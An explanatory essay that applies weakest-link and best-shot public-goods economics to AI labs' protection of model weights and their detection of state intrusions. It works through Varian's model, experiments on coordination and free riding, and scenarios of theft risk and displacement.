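# Preventing Theft and Detecting Intrusions at AI Labs: Weakest-Link and Best-Shot Security

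## What are weakest-link and best-shot goods, and how do they apply to AI labs?

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Foreign intelligence services want those models, and the labs differ in how well they guard them. One argument about how to respond starts from a difference between theft and detection. A state can obtain a frontier model by stealing from one poorly protected lab, however carefully the others guard theirs, but any lab that notices a state's intrusion can warn the rest.

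The economist Jack Hirshleifer described these two situations in 1983 as "weakest-link" and "best-shot" goods. In his terms, the argument is that preventing the theft of AI models is a weakest-link good, while detecting a state's campaign and sharing its traces is a best-shot good. If that is right, effort on prevention helps most at the worst-protected lab, and effort on detection at the lab that is already best at it.

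### Three ways of combining effort

A public good is a benefit that is hard to withhold from anyone and that one party can enjoy without reducing it for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. People get the benefit whether or not they help provide it, so each has a reason to free ride, which means contributing little or nothing while enjoying what others provide. Computer security has the same problem. According to *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026), private organisations underinvest in it because they cannot capture the full social value of their improvements.

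How much free riding matters depends on how the separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer's name for the rule that combines them was the "social composition function", and Sandler (2006) traced its consequences for military alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons. "Aggregation rule" is a plainer term for the same thing. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the efforts of n parties and G for the amount of the good that everyone ends up with. The three standard rules are:

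- Weakest link: G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest effort.
- Best shot: G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest effort.
- Total effort: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, the sum.

Suppose three parties put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The good comes to 2 under the weakest-link rule, 9 under best shot and 16 under total effort. If the middle party goes from 5 to 8, the total-effort good rises to 19, but the weakest-link good stays at 2 and the best-shot good at 9. If instead the lowest party goes from 2 to 4, the weakest-link good doubles. Anyone who wants more of the good therefore has to know which rule applies before deciding whose effort to fund.

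Hirshleifer's example was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each landowner builds the dyke along his own piece of coast. The blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) retells it with four landowners. If Carl builds a low dyke, the sea comes in over his land and floods Andy's too, however high Andy has built his. The island is only as well protected as its lowest stretch of dyke, just as a convoy can sail only as fast as its slowest ship.

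The economist Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, where he explains all three rules using city walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of everyone who builds it, the rule is total effort. If the wall varies in height and the defence is only as good as its lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, the rule is best shot.

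Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* that a program's correctness can depend on the most careless programmer, who introduces the vulnerability, while testing for vulnerabilities may depend on the sum of everyone's work. The argument about AI labs likewise applies different rules to two tasks, prevention and detection.

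### What a thief would take, and why a state would want it

AI labs need to protect the file or files that hold a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that give it its abilities. Producing them takes large amounts of data, computing power and research. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on securing weights that shaped much of the later discussion. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now several generations old.

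A thief skips all of that. According to RAND, anyone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the architecture to run the model. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The architecture is the model's structure before training, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The size of the weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice or block than copying a page of research notes.

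Anyone who holds the weights can also use and modify the model without its developer's oversight, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes. The developer can no longer refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recorded no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

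States have reasons to steal model weights beyond saving the cost of training. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that weights are priority targets for intelligence services because they now represent billions of dollars of research and development and many people expect them to bring geopolitical advantage. The experts consulted for the paper consistently reported that states are actively targeting American AI capabilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) considers a more specific target, a model that can automate AI research. Such a model could help build its own successor, so a state that stole it would gain a faster research programme as well as the model itself. A state might also break in to stop a rival from having such a model.

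RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on which attackers a system can likely thwart. SL1 is enough for amateurs, and SL2 for most opportunistic attempts by professionals. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is the first level that covers states. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes it as protection from the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, including many foreign intelligence agencies. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted a standard for SL5, assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

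### Preventing an intrusion and detecting one

Prevention keeps attackers from reaching the weights or taking them. RAND's recommendations for prevention include cutting the number of people who have access, encrypting the weights, and physically limiting how much data can leave the machines that store them. Detection means noticing an attacker who is trying to get in or already has. To do this, a lab logs every sensitive interaction with the weights, runs software that flags unusual behaviour, and sets out honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to attract intruders. State hackers are hard to detect. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent attackers, a class that includes state hackers, stay inside their targets for years before anyone discovers them.

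Preventing theft and detecting intrusions overlap in practice. When a lab moves all copies of its weights onto a few closely controlled and monitored machines, attackers have fewer machines to target and staff have fewer to watch. But successful prevention keeps the weights from being stolen, while successful detection produces knowledge. Much of that knowledge takes the form of indicators, which are traces that help others recognise the same attack, such as an internet address, a malicious file or a pattern of behaviour.

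A lab can give an indicator to ten others and still have it, as with a public good, but indicators don't fully fit that definition because a lab can easily keep one to itself. Blomquist and colleagues use the standard term "club good" for something that many can use at once but that its owner can withhold, and they give academic journals as an example. Gekker and colleagues find that AI organisations often fail to pass such knowledge on, so an attack that one has discovered remains unknown to the others until it happens again. The best-shot claim therefore has to cover detection and sharing together. If the earlier efforts of 2, 5 and 9 now represent the three labs' skill at detection, and the lab at 9 shares nothing, the other two have only the lab at 5 to rely on.

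### The mapping as a hypothesis

For prevention, the public good is a world in which no hostile state holds a stolen frontier model. Suppose three labs have models of similar ability and protect them at SL2, SL3 and SL4. A state's ordinary hacking operations would probably fail at the SL4 lab but would have a good chance at the other two. The state needs only one success, so the proposed rule is the minimum security level among the labs. This rule depends on the models being close substitutes. If the SL4 lab is far ahead of the others, a state that steals from the SL2 lab gets a much less valuable model.

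For detection, the good is a warning that reaches every target in time to be useful, and the proposed rule is the maximum, or best-shot, rule. This assumes that a state uses recognisably similar methods against several labs. Gekker and colleagues offer some support for this assumption, describing state attackers as sharing tools and techniques across campaigns while defenders often work alone. Chowdhury et al. (2016) also treat detection this way in an economic model of price-fixing. In their model, the antitrust authorities' search follows the best-shot rule, while the colluding firms' concealment follows the weakest-link rule because the least careful firm can expose the whole cartel.

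No published work appears to apply both labels to AI lab security, though some related work exists. The argument here applies older theory, and its mapping of rules to tasks is a hypothesis to test. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) finds weakest-link dynamics among AI agents that share an online environment, where one careless operator can contaminate the environment for everyone, but it is not about theft. Blomquist and colleagues apply all three rules to AI safety in general, and reserve best shot for technical breakthroughs that everyone can then adopt, such as better ways of proving that software behaves as intended.

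They classify monitoring as a weakest-link good, which counts against the hypothesis. Their analogy is with disease, where an outbreak can begin anywhere, so surveillance has to work everywhere. The same would apply if a state attacked only one lab, because the traces would exist only on that lab's systems and an excellent detection team at another company would have nothing to find.

Prevention can also be described as a "weakest-target" game, which Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) add to the three classic rules in *Secure or Insure*. In this game, the attacker compromises whoever has the lowest protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. The theft of a competitor's weights looks like this to a well-guarded lab, whose own files are still in place. Brooks makes a related objection to Anarchia itself in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. A nervous landowner can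 build a dyke around his entire plot, including the inland side, so that his neighbour's neglect cannot flood him. On this account, private protection is possible but wasteful. On a square island with two owners, Brooks reckons, the nervous one would build three sides' worth of dyke and his neighbour another two, for a total of five, whereas a joint dyke around the coast would take four.

A lab can protect its own weights, but it cannot by itself stop a state from getting a comparable model elsewhere. Whether the weakest-link description fits therefore depends on whose loss one is counting. For the lab's shareholders, security is largely a private matter, apart from the new competitor that a theft might create. The description does fit for the public, or for a government that wants to keep frontier models from a rival.

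The weakest-link and best-shot rules, which take the minimum or maximum across labs, are only approximate when the labs' outcomes are independent. Suppose that three labs have independent 90%, 90% and 50% chances of getting through a year without losing their weights. The chance that none of them loses its weights is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40%, which is lower than the weakest lab's 50%. If the labs have independent 20%, 20% and 60% chances of detecting a campaign against all three, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4), or about 74%, which is higher than the best lab's 60%. The rules hold exactly, giving 50% and 60%, only when the labs' outcomes are tied together, so that any attack that beats a strong lab also beats the weaker ones, and the best detection team notices any intrusion that a weaker team notices.

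## How much security would labs supply on their own under each rule?

The three aggregation rules do not by themselves determine how much effort a lab will choose to make when it pays the full cost and its rivals share the benefit. Varian worked out that choice in a small model. Other economists have run experiments that put students in the same position and paid them based on their own and their partners' choices.

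### A lab's choice in Varian's model

In the model, party i picks an effort xᵢ and receives

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

F is the combined effort under whichever rule applies, and P(F) is the chance that the system holds, which rises with F at a decreasing rate. vᵢ is the value of success to party i, and cᵢ is party i's cost per unit of effort. Success can be a year without a theft by a hostile state, or a timely warning of a state's campaign.

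For example, if P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the chance of success is zero with no effort, 63% with an effort of 1, 86% with 2 and 95% with 3. Success is worth 10 to each of three labs. A unit of effort costs 1 at lab 1, 2 at lab 2 and 5 at lab 3, perhaps because lab 3 has older systems or more staff who need access to the weights.

If security depended on a single lab, that lab would add effort until the value of a little more equaled its cost, c. At effort x, more effort raises the chance of success at a rate of e^(−x), which is worth 10e^(−x) to the lab. The lab therefore stops at x = ln(10/c), where the chance of success is 1 − c/10.

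| Lab | Cost per unit of effort | Effort it would choose alone | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.69 | 50% |

To predict what labs will do when they depend on each other, Varian looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no lab would gain by changing only its own. There may be another outcome that all the labs would prefer, so Varian compares the equilibrium with the social optimum, the levels of effort that maximize the sum of the labs' payoffs.

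### Weakest link: the lab with the highest costs sets the level

Suppose m is the lower of lab 2's and lab 3's efforts. If lab 1 goes above m, it pays more without raising the group's security. If it goes below m, the group's security falls to lab 1's level. So lab 1 matches m, as long as m is no higher than 2.30, the most it would want to pay for. The same reasoning applies to labs 2 and 3, with limits of 1.61 and 0.69.

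The labs settle only where all three make the same effort, and lab 3 won't go past 0.69, so every common effort from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium. The highest gives a 50% chance of success. In the lowest, no lab spends anything, because one lab's spending achieves nothing while the others spend nothing. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, also prove, under much more general assumptions about what the parties want, that any common effort is an equilibrium if it is no higher than the lowest of the parties' individually preferred levels.

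At the social optimum the labs also make equal efforts, since any effort above the minimum is wasted. Raising the common effort x by one unit costs the three labs 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 in total. The gain is worth 10e^(−x) to each lab, or 30e^(−x) altogether. Setting 30e^(−x) equal to 8 gives x = 1.32 and a 73% chance of success. Even in the best equilibrium, the chance of success is 23 percentage points lower.

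Lab 3 stops at 0.69 because beyond that point a further unit of effort would cost it 5 and bring it less than 5. It has no reason to count the benefit to labs 1 and 2, which would be willing to go higher. The resulting shortfall isn't free riding in the usual sense, because every lab contributes to the security it enjoys.

Moving from the best equilibrium to the optimum would raise lab 1's payoff from 4.3 to 6.0 and lab 2's from 3.6 to 4.7, but it would cut lab 3's from 1.5 to 0.7. Hirshleifer's correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) describes this conflict. Everyone wants more of the good up to the lowest level that any party prefers, but beyond that level one party can gain only at another's expense. Labs 1 and 2 gain 2.8 between them and lab 3 loses 0.8, so they could compensate lab 3 and still come out ahead. A legal minimum could also require the higher effort, though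 lab 3 would then bear the loss.

### Why identical labs do not fall short

If all three labs instead have a cost of 2 per unit of effort, each would choose 1.61 alone, so the best weakest-link equilibrium is 1.61, with an 80% chance of success. For the group, the marginal cost of common effort is 6 and the marginal benefit is 30e^(−x). These are also equal at 1.61, so there is no longer a shortfall.

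Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical parties. Under the weakest-link rule, a lab can't rely on the others' effort, because its own effort caps the security everyone gets. If the three labs are identical, each one's costs and benefits are a third of the group's, so the level of security that is best for each lab is also best for the group.

Any inefficiency under this rule must then come from differences between the labs or from a failure to coordinate on the best equilibrium. When every lab values success equally, the best equilibrium depends on the highest cost in the group, while the optimum depends on the average cost. In the original example, the highest cost is 5 and the average is 2.67. A lab with a cost of 2.67 would choose the optimal 1.32.

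More labs make this worse, because another lab can lower the minimum but can't raise it. If a fourth lab with a cost of 8 joins the original three, the chance of success in the best equilibrium falls from 50% to 20%. Suppose instead that each lab's cost is drawn uniformly at random between 1 and 5. With three labs, the highest cost averages 4, so the chance of success in the best equilibrium averages 60%. With nine labs, the highest cost averages 4.6, and the average chance of success drops to 54%.

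Low stakes have the same effect as high costs, because each lab's choice depends on the ratio of v to c. A lab with a cost of 1 would also stop at 0.69 if success were worth 2 to it instead of 10. A company that has little to lose from a stolen model can therefore limit the whole group's security, even if good security would be cheap for it.

The result for identical labs may also not hold for AI labs, because Varian's optimum counts only the benefits to the parties themselves. If preventing theft is also worth 30 to the public, the optimum for three identical labs with a cost of 2 rises from 80% to 90%, but the labs still stop at 80%. This gap may matter more to a government worried about a hostile state than any difference between the labs.

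Varian also assumes that the parties know each other's costs, which competing companies mostly don't. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study the weakest-link rule when each party knows only its own cost. Even if the parties start out identical, there are several equilibria, and the best is inefficient. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) later find in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* that all parties benefit when even one of them can expect lower costs. Letting the parties talk before they choose can also help, but not if the messages they can send are too crude.

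The model also leaves out each lab's private interest in protecting its own weights, so well-protected labs will probably spend more than it predicts. Under a strict weakest-link rule, that extra spending does not make the group more secure.

### Which weakest-link equilibrium to expect

The model doesn't determine where between 0 and 0.69 the labs will end up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) took the top of the range as the reasonable outcome, since every party prefers it to the rest. Varian agrees and shows that the parties reach that outcome if they move in turn and each can see the earlier choices. If lab 1 chooses 0.69 first, the others do best by matching it. Lab 1 has no reason to choose less, and choosing more would be a waste because lab 3 wouldn't follow.

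Cornes and Hartley give a reason to doubt that labs would reach the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule. They treat that rule as the extreme case of a family of smoother rules, in which one lab's low effort does a lot of damage but others can partly make up for it. Each smoother rule has a single equilibrium. As the rules approach the weakest-link case, this equilibrium approaches one point in the range of weakest-link equilibria, but typically not the best one.

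### Best shot: one lab pays, and it may be the wrong one

Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, so in equilibrium only one lab contributes. The obvious candidate is lab 1, which has the lowest costs. It supplies an effort of 2.30, which gives a 90% chance of success. Lab 1's payoff is 6.7, while labs 2 and 3 get 9 each.

Under this rule, it is efficient for one lab to do all the work. Hirshleifer found that, generally, only the parties with the lowest costs should contribute. But lab 1 does too little, because it counts the 10 that success is worth to itself and ignores the 20 it is worth to the others. At the social optimum, the labs' combined marginal benefit, 30e^(−x), equals lab 1's cost of 1 per unit of effort, which gives an effort of 3.40 and a 97% chance of success.

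The chance of failure is 10%, three times as high as it should be (3.3%). With nine labs, it would be nine times as high as it should be, because lab 1 would still stop at 2.30 even though its work would be worth three times as much to the group. Identical labs would also supply too little security under the best-shot rule, but not under the weakest-link rule.

More labs can still help here when costs differ, because a newcomer may have a lower cost than any existing lab. If costs are again random draws between 1 and 5 and the lab with the lowest cost does the work, the chance of success averages 80% with three labs and 86% with nine.

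But the lab with the lowest cost may not be the one that supplies security. Suppose lab 2 supplies 1.61, which gives an 80% chance of success. Lab 1 then gets 8.0 if it supplies nothing and only 6.7 if it supplies its preferred 2.30, so it supplies nothing. Lab 2 can't gain by changing its effort either, because no one else is supplying anything. This is a second equilibrium, with twice the chance of failure of the first.

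Varian's paper misses the outcome in which lab 2 supplies 1.61 and lab 1 supplies nothing, because it treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, where that outcome can't last if the labs choose simultaneously. Under total effort, lab 1 could add 0.69 to lab 2's 1.61 and raise its own payoff from 8.0 to 8.3. Lab 2 would then cut back and lab 1 would make up the difference, until lab 1 was doing everything. Under best shot, lab 1 can't build on lab 2's work, so it would have to duplicate the first 1.61 before its effort made any difference.

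Lab 3 can't end up as the sole provider in this example. It would supply only 0.69, for a 50% chance of success. Lab 1 would get 5.0 by relying on lab 3 and 6.7 by supplying security itself, so it would supply it. Lab 1 will free ride only on a lab that is nearly as good, which here means one with a cost of at most about 3.3.

In detection, the lab with the best security team may leave the work to a lab with a good but weaker team. Each would prefer the other to pay, so each has a reason to commit early and visibly to doing little. If both wait, no one watches for intrusions, and if both pay, lab 2 wastes the 3.2 it spends.

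### Free riding in best-shot experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules on paid subjects. Theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. The results strongly confirmed this when subjects moved in turn, but when they submitted sealed bids at the same time, they only partly achieved the ideal outcome.

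In the best-shot game, which Duffy and Feltovich reran in *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, two players invest in turn, and the larger investment, Q, sets the size of a shared project. Each player receives Q(41 − Q)/20 minus 1.65 for each unit they invest. A player who provides the project alone does best to invest 4, which earns that player 0.80 and the partner 7.40. So if the first player invests nothing, the second does best to invest 4.

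The 76 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates who played the game learned this gradually. In the first five of 30 rounds, the first players invested between 3 and 4 on average. In the last five rounds they invested about 1, and the most common choice was 0. When the first player invested 0, the second players invested about 3, although 4 would have earned them the most. Duffy and Feltovich suggest that some were trying to build a reputation for not giving in.

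*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) compared best shot with total effort more directly. In the experiment, 126 students at the University of Wisconsin played in pairs for 14 rounds, with changing partners. One player in each pair valued the good slightly more and would have bought 9 units alone, while the other would have bought 8. Each student played one of three games: total effort with simultaneous choices, total effort with the keener player moving first, or best shot with the keener player moving first.

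In all three games, purely self-interested players would leave one person to pay for everything. In the last five rounds, one player paid for everything in 61% of the best-shot pairs, compared with 17% of the total-effort pairs who moved in turn and 1% of those who chose simultaneously. In the best-shot game, the player who valued the good more free rode and earned $1.14, while the partner earned $0.35. Lab 1 likewise free rides on lab 2 in the second equilibrium above.

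Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness. Under total effort, two people can split the cost without wasting anything, and many students insisted on something close to that. Under best shot, a second contribution is wasted, so two people can't sensibly share the work, and most students accepted the unequal result. If detection is a best-shot good, labs are unlikely to share its cost out of goodwill. If it is closer to total effort, they might contribute more than they would from self-interest alone.

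### Coordination failure in weakest-link experiments

In theory, the weakest-link rule should cause less trouble, especially for identical players. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested it on groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each student then received $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort.

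Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Any number from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. The students had identical payoffs and all did best when everyone chose 7, so no one could gain from free riding. The only risk in choosing 7 was that someone else might choose a low number. A student who chose 7 when the group's minimum was 1 earned $0.10.

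Students in the experiment started with widely scattered effort levels, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing the lowest. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing the highest. When the same groups returned to the original game, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game but lacked confidence in one another.

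Suppose each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then earns more on average than choosing 1 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others choose 7. In a group of 15, this means each of the other 14 has to be about 95% likely to choose 7, compared with about 71% each in a group of three and 50% in a pair.

Smaller groups did better. Among students who kept the same partner (one group had three members), 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend. Gillet and Van Vugt also report that Hirshleifer's prediction of efficiency held up in experiments with two players and fared well with three.

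The experimenters also ran a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Those groups, usually of nine, didn't fall to the lowest effort, and almost all of them settled at their first-round median. Crawford attributes the difference to players adjusting to what they have just seen. One low choice can set the minimum for a group of fifteen but barely moves the median of a group of nine.

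### When no one knows how much effort is enough

The students in these games knew what each level of effort would achieve, but a lab defending itself against a state doesn't know how much security will be enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) studied a simplified version of this problem with university students in Vienna.

Students played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. If a group failed to reach a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to contribute at least the threshold amount. Under the total-effort rule, the group's combined contribution had to reach a threshold ten times as high. Some groups knew that the weakest-link threshold was 15 tokens, while others knew only that it was between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20. Contributing 15 tokens cost a student €3.50, not counting the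 small return that each contributed token paid to every group member.

Each student played once with no communication and then again in a new group, this time after everyone had made a public but non-binding pledge. With pledges, groups had these average chances of reaching the threshold:

| Rule | Threshold known | Slightly uncertain | Very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
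| Total effort | 60% | 74% | 50% |

In theory, wide uncertainty should have been worse for total effort than for weakest link. Under total effort, it removes the cooperative equilibrium because no single contribution makes much difference to whether the group succeeds. Under weakest link, cooperative equilibria survive because each member can still spoil the result for everyone. Among the students, however, wide uncertainty was worse for weakest link, and most of those groups failed to reach a cooperative equilibrium.

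Under weakest link, uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution, but a few students gave much less, and they caused most of the damage. The share giving fewer than 15 tokens rose from 1% when the threshold was known to 17% under wide uncertainty, including 5% who gave nothing. If one person in twenty gives nothing, about 40% of groups of ten will include at least one such person, compared with 14% of groups of three, and the other members can't make up for it.

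Pledges helped a great deal. Without them, weakest-link groups had only a 30% chance of success when the threshold was known and a 2% chance when it was very uncertain. The pledges were not binding, but students were more likely to keep theirs when others had promised similar amounts.

These percentages come from only eight to ten groups per condition, and the total-effort results conflict with earlier work. As Carlsson and colleagues note, Barrett and Dannenberg found in 2012 that wide uncertainty cut success under total effort from 80% to 7%. Students in the later study kept their pledges more faithfully and hadn't played practice rounds in which they could watch others hold back. The evidence that uncertainty hurts weakest-link groups is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't hurt total-effort groups.

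### From students to AI companies

Frontier labs have some advantages over these students. There are only a few labs, they deal with each other for years, and they can talk. The fixed pairs in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiment resemble labs more closely than the groups of 15 do. The Vienna results suggest that even non-binding public commitments to a clear, specific level of security could be worth having.

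Labs also face problems that the students in the experiment didn't. The students all had the same costs, so they had no conflict like the one between lab 3 and the others in Varian's model. Van Huyck and colleagues also told every student the group's lowest effort after each round, while a lab can't easily see how well its rivals protect their weights and may learn of a weakness only after a theft, if at all. Finally, no student gained from another's costs, but labs compete, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

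The students also had less at stake, since trusting the wrong people could lose them about a dollar in a round. A company that could lose billions would presumably think harder, but many people make its security decisions, and a board's commitment doesn't guarantee that every team follows it. The experiments offer little guidance on the net effect of these differences.

In every experiment, the researchers chose the aggregation rule and built it into the payoffs. Their results therefore show how people behave when the weakest or the best effort determines the outcome. Whether theft and detection at AI labs work that way depends on how attackers choose their targets and how much one victim's discovery of an intrusion helps the next victim.

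## Does keeping model weights from being stolen depend on the least-protected lab?

Suppose a hostile state wants a frontier model and five labs each have one. At four labs, a serious attempt to steal the weights has a 2% chance of success in a given year. At the fifth, which has weaker security, the chance is 30%. If the state attacks only the fifth lab, the risk of a theft is 30%, and better security at the other four won't lower it.

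Preventing theft is a strict weakest-link good only if the labs' models are near substitutes for the thief, one stolen copy is enough, and the thief knows which lab is weakest. Each of these conditions is only partly true of AI labs.

### Five labs and three kinds of attack

A state with enough hackers might attack all five labs. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, and pᵢ is the chance of success at lab i, the chance that at least one succeeds is

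1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the labs together. In the example this is 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.70), or 35.4%. Alternatively, the state may have the resources for only one attempt and no idea which lab is weakest. If it picks at random, the risk is the average of the five, 7.6%.

| How the state attacks | Risk of a theft | If the weak lab halves its risk | If one strong lab halves its risk |
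|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, at the weakest lab | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| One attempt, at a random lab | 7.6% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Independent attempts at all five | 35.4% | 21.6% | 34.8% |

The weak lab matters most in every row. When the state attacks every lab, halving the weak lab's risk lowers the total by 13.8 percentage points, and halving a strong lab's risk lowers it by 0.7. Most of that difference arises because halving removes 15 points of risk at the weak lab and only one at a strong lab. Removing a single point at the weak lab lowers the total by 0.92 points, compared with 0.66 at a strong lab.

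When the state attacks every lab, improving the weak lab first makes sense unless a strong lab can remove a point of risk for less than about 70% of what it costs the weak lab. That seems unlikely, since a well-protected lab has presumably taken the cheap precautions already. The strong lab's improvement still helps the group in this case, but it wouldn't if the state attacked only the weakest lab. If the state picks a lab at random, removing a point of risk is worth the same at any lab, and prevention behaves like a total-effort good.

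### Displacement

The example has only one weak lab. Suppose instead that one lab has a 30% risk, another has 25%, and the other three have 2% each. If the lab at 30% improves to 2%, a state that always picks the weakest target moves on to the lab at 25%. The improved lab is now safe from this state, but the risk of a theft somewhere has fallen by only five percentage points.

This is displacement, an attacker's move from a well-protected target to a less protected one. It gives a lab a reason to be slightly better protected than its nearest rival, but that does little for anyone else. It also changes which lab gets the chance to detect the state's campaign. If a government improves security one lab at a time, the risk will fall only slightly until it reaches the last weak lab, when the risk drops from 25% to 2%. A security floor, a minimum level of protection that every covered lab must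 meet, achieves the whole reduction at once if labs comply.

Displacement matters less when the state attacks every lab anyway. Repairing security at the lab with a 30% risk of theft then cuts the total risk from 50.6% to 30.8%, even if security at the lab with a 25% risk doesn't improve.

### When one lab's model is worth more

A state choosing which lab's model to steal has to weigh each model's value against the chance of success. Suppose the leading lab's model is worth 100 to the state and an attempt to steal it has a 2% chance of success, while a weaker lab's model is worth 5 and an attempt has a 30% chance. An attempt on the leading lab is then worth 2 on average, and an attempt on the weaker lab 1.5. If both attempts cost the same, the state attacks the leading lab even though it is better protected.

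If the leader then halves its risk to 1%, an attempt there is worth only 1, and the state switches to the weaker lab. This displacement helps the public because the state ends up pursuing a much less valuable model. The leader's extra security was useful even though the leader was never the weakest link.

How close the labs are in capability therefore matters a good deal. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage judged in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. A state that wants a capable model for general use would probably accept one a few months behind. A few months might matter much more if the model can automate AI research.

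The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A state has little reason to steal a closed model that is no better than the best open one. The security of the least-protected lab therefore matters only if that lab has a model better than the best open one.

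For labs that are ahead of the open models, the lead is roughly what a thief gains. If a new model is ten months ahead, a state that steals it immediately gains ten months, while one that takes six months to steal it gains four. Once any developer openly releases a model of the same ability, the other labs' security no longer keeps that ability from anyone.

A stolen model may be more dangerous than an open one of similar ability, so the comparison isn't exact. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of open models can filter harmful material out of the training data, and that stolen closed models might lack any such precautions.

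### Several thieves with different aims

A state that has stolen a model can copy it as often as it likes, so it gains little by stealing a similar model from a second lab. But one state's copy doesn't help another state that wants the model. If three states each have an independent 30% chance of stealing the model from the weak lab, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The harm could also grow with each state that gets a copy.

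Different attackers may find different labs easiest to enter. One state might have recruited an employee at a lab with excellent computer security, while another relies entirely on remote hacking. No single ranking of the labs would then describe both threats, and a minimum standard that covers only network security would not address the recruited employee.

Some attackers may want to sabotage a model rather than copy it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is also meant to stop attackers from poisoning a model's inputs or making it unavailable. A state that wants to slow the leading lab's research has to attack that lab, so poor security at a lab far behind doesn't help the state.

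States can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Just Security, a site on law and security policy, describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used fraudulent accounts to extract outputs from frontier models. It notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much of a model's ability such a campaign transfers. If it transfers most of it, better protection of the weights may push states towards distillation.

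### Finding the weakest lab

Outsiders know little about how well labs protect their weights. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that a company couldn't demonstrate its security level even if it wanted to. But an intelligence service can learn more by recruiting staff, scanning systems for known flaws and attempting small break-ins to see what happens. Some labs also state in their published policies which attackers they don't expect to stop.

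The state doesn't need perfect information to cause most of the damage. In the original example, suppose it picks the weak lab 60% of the time and each strong lab 10% of the time. The risk is then 18.8%, compared with 7.6% for a random choice and 30% for a fully informed one. Secrecy about security therefore offers some protection, but it also prevents the labs from checking whether their rivals are doing their share.

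### A defender who must hold every site

So far we have treated each lab's risk as a fixed number. In practice it depends on how much the defender and the attacker spend and where. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys a family of models for this problem called Colonel Blotto games, which date back to 1921. Two players divide limited resources among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it.

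In the weakest-link version, a defender with budget X protects n sites against an attacker with budget Y. The defender succeeds only by holding every site, while the attacker needs to break into just one. When both play as well as they can, the defender's chance of success is

- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY
- 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY.

The defender's best strategy is to protect every site equally, at a level chosen at random so that the attacker can't predict it. The attacker spends everything on one randomly chosen site. If the attacker spends Y, the defender must therefore spend about nY across n sites to have even odds, because it has to match the attack at every site.

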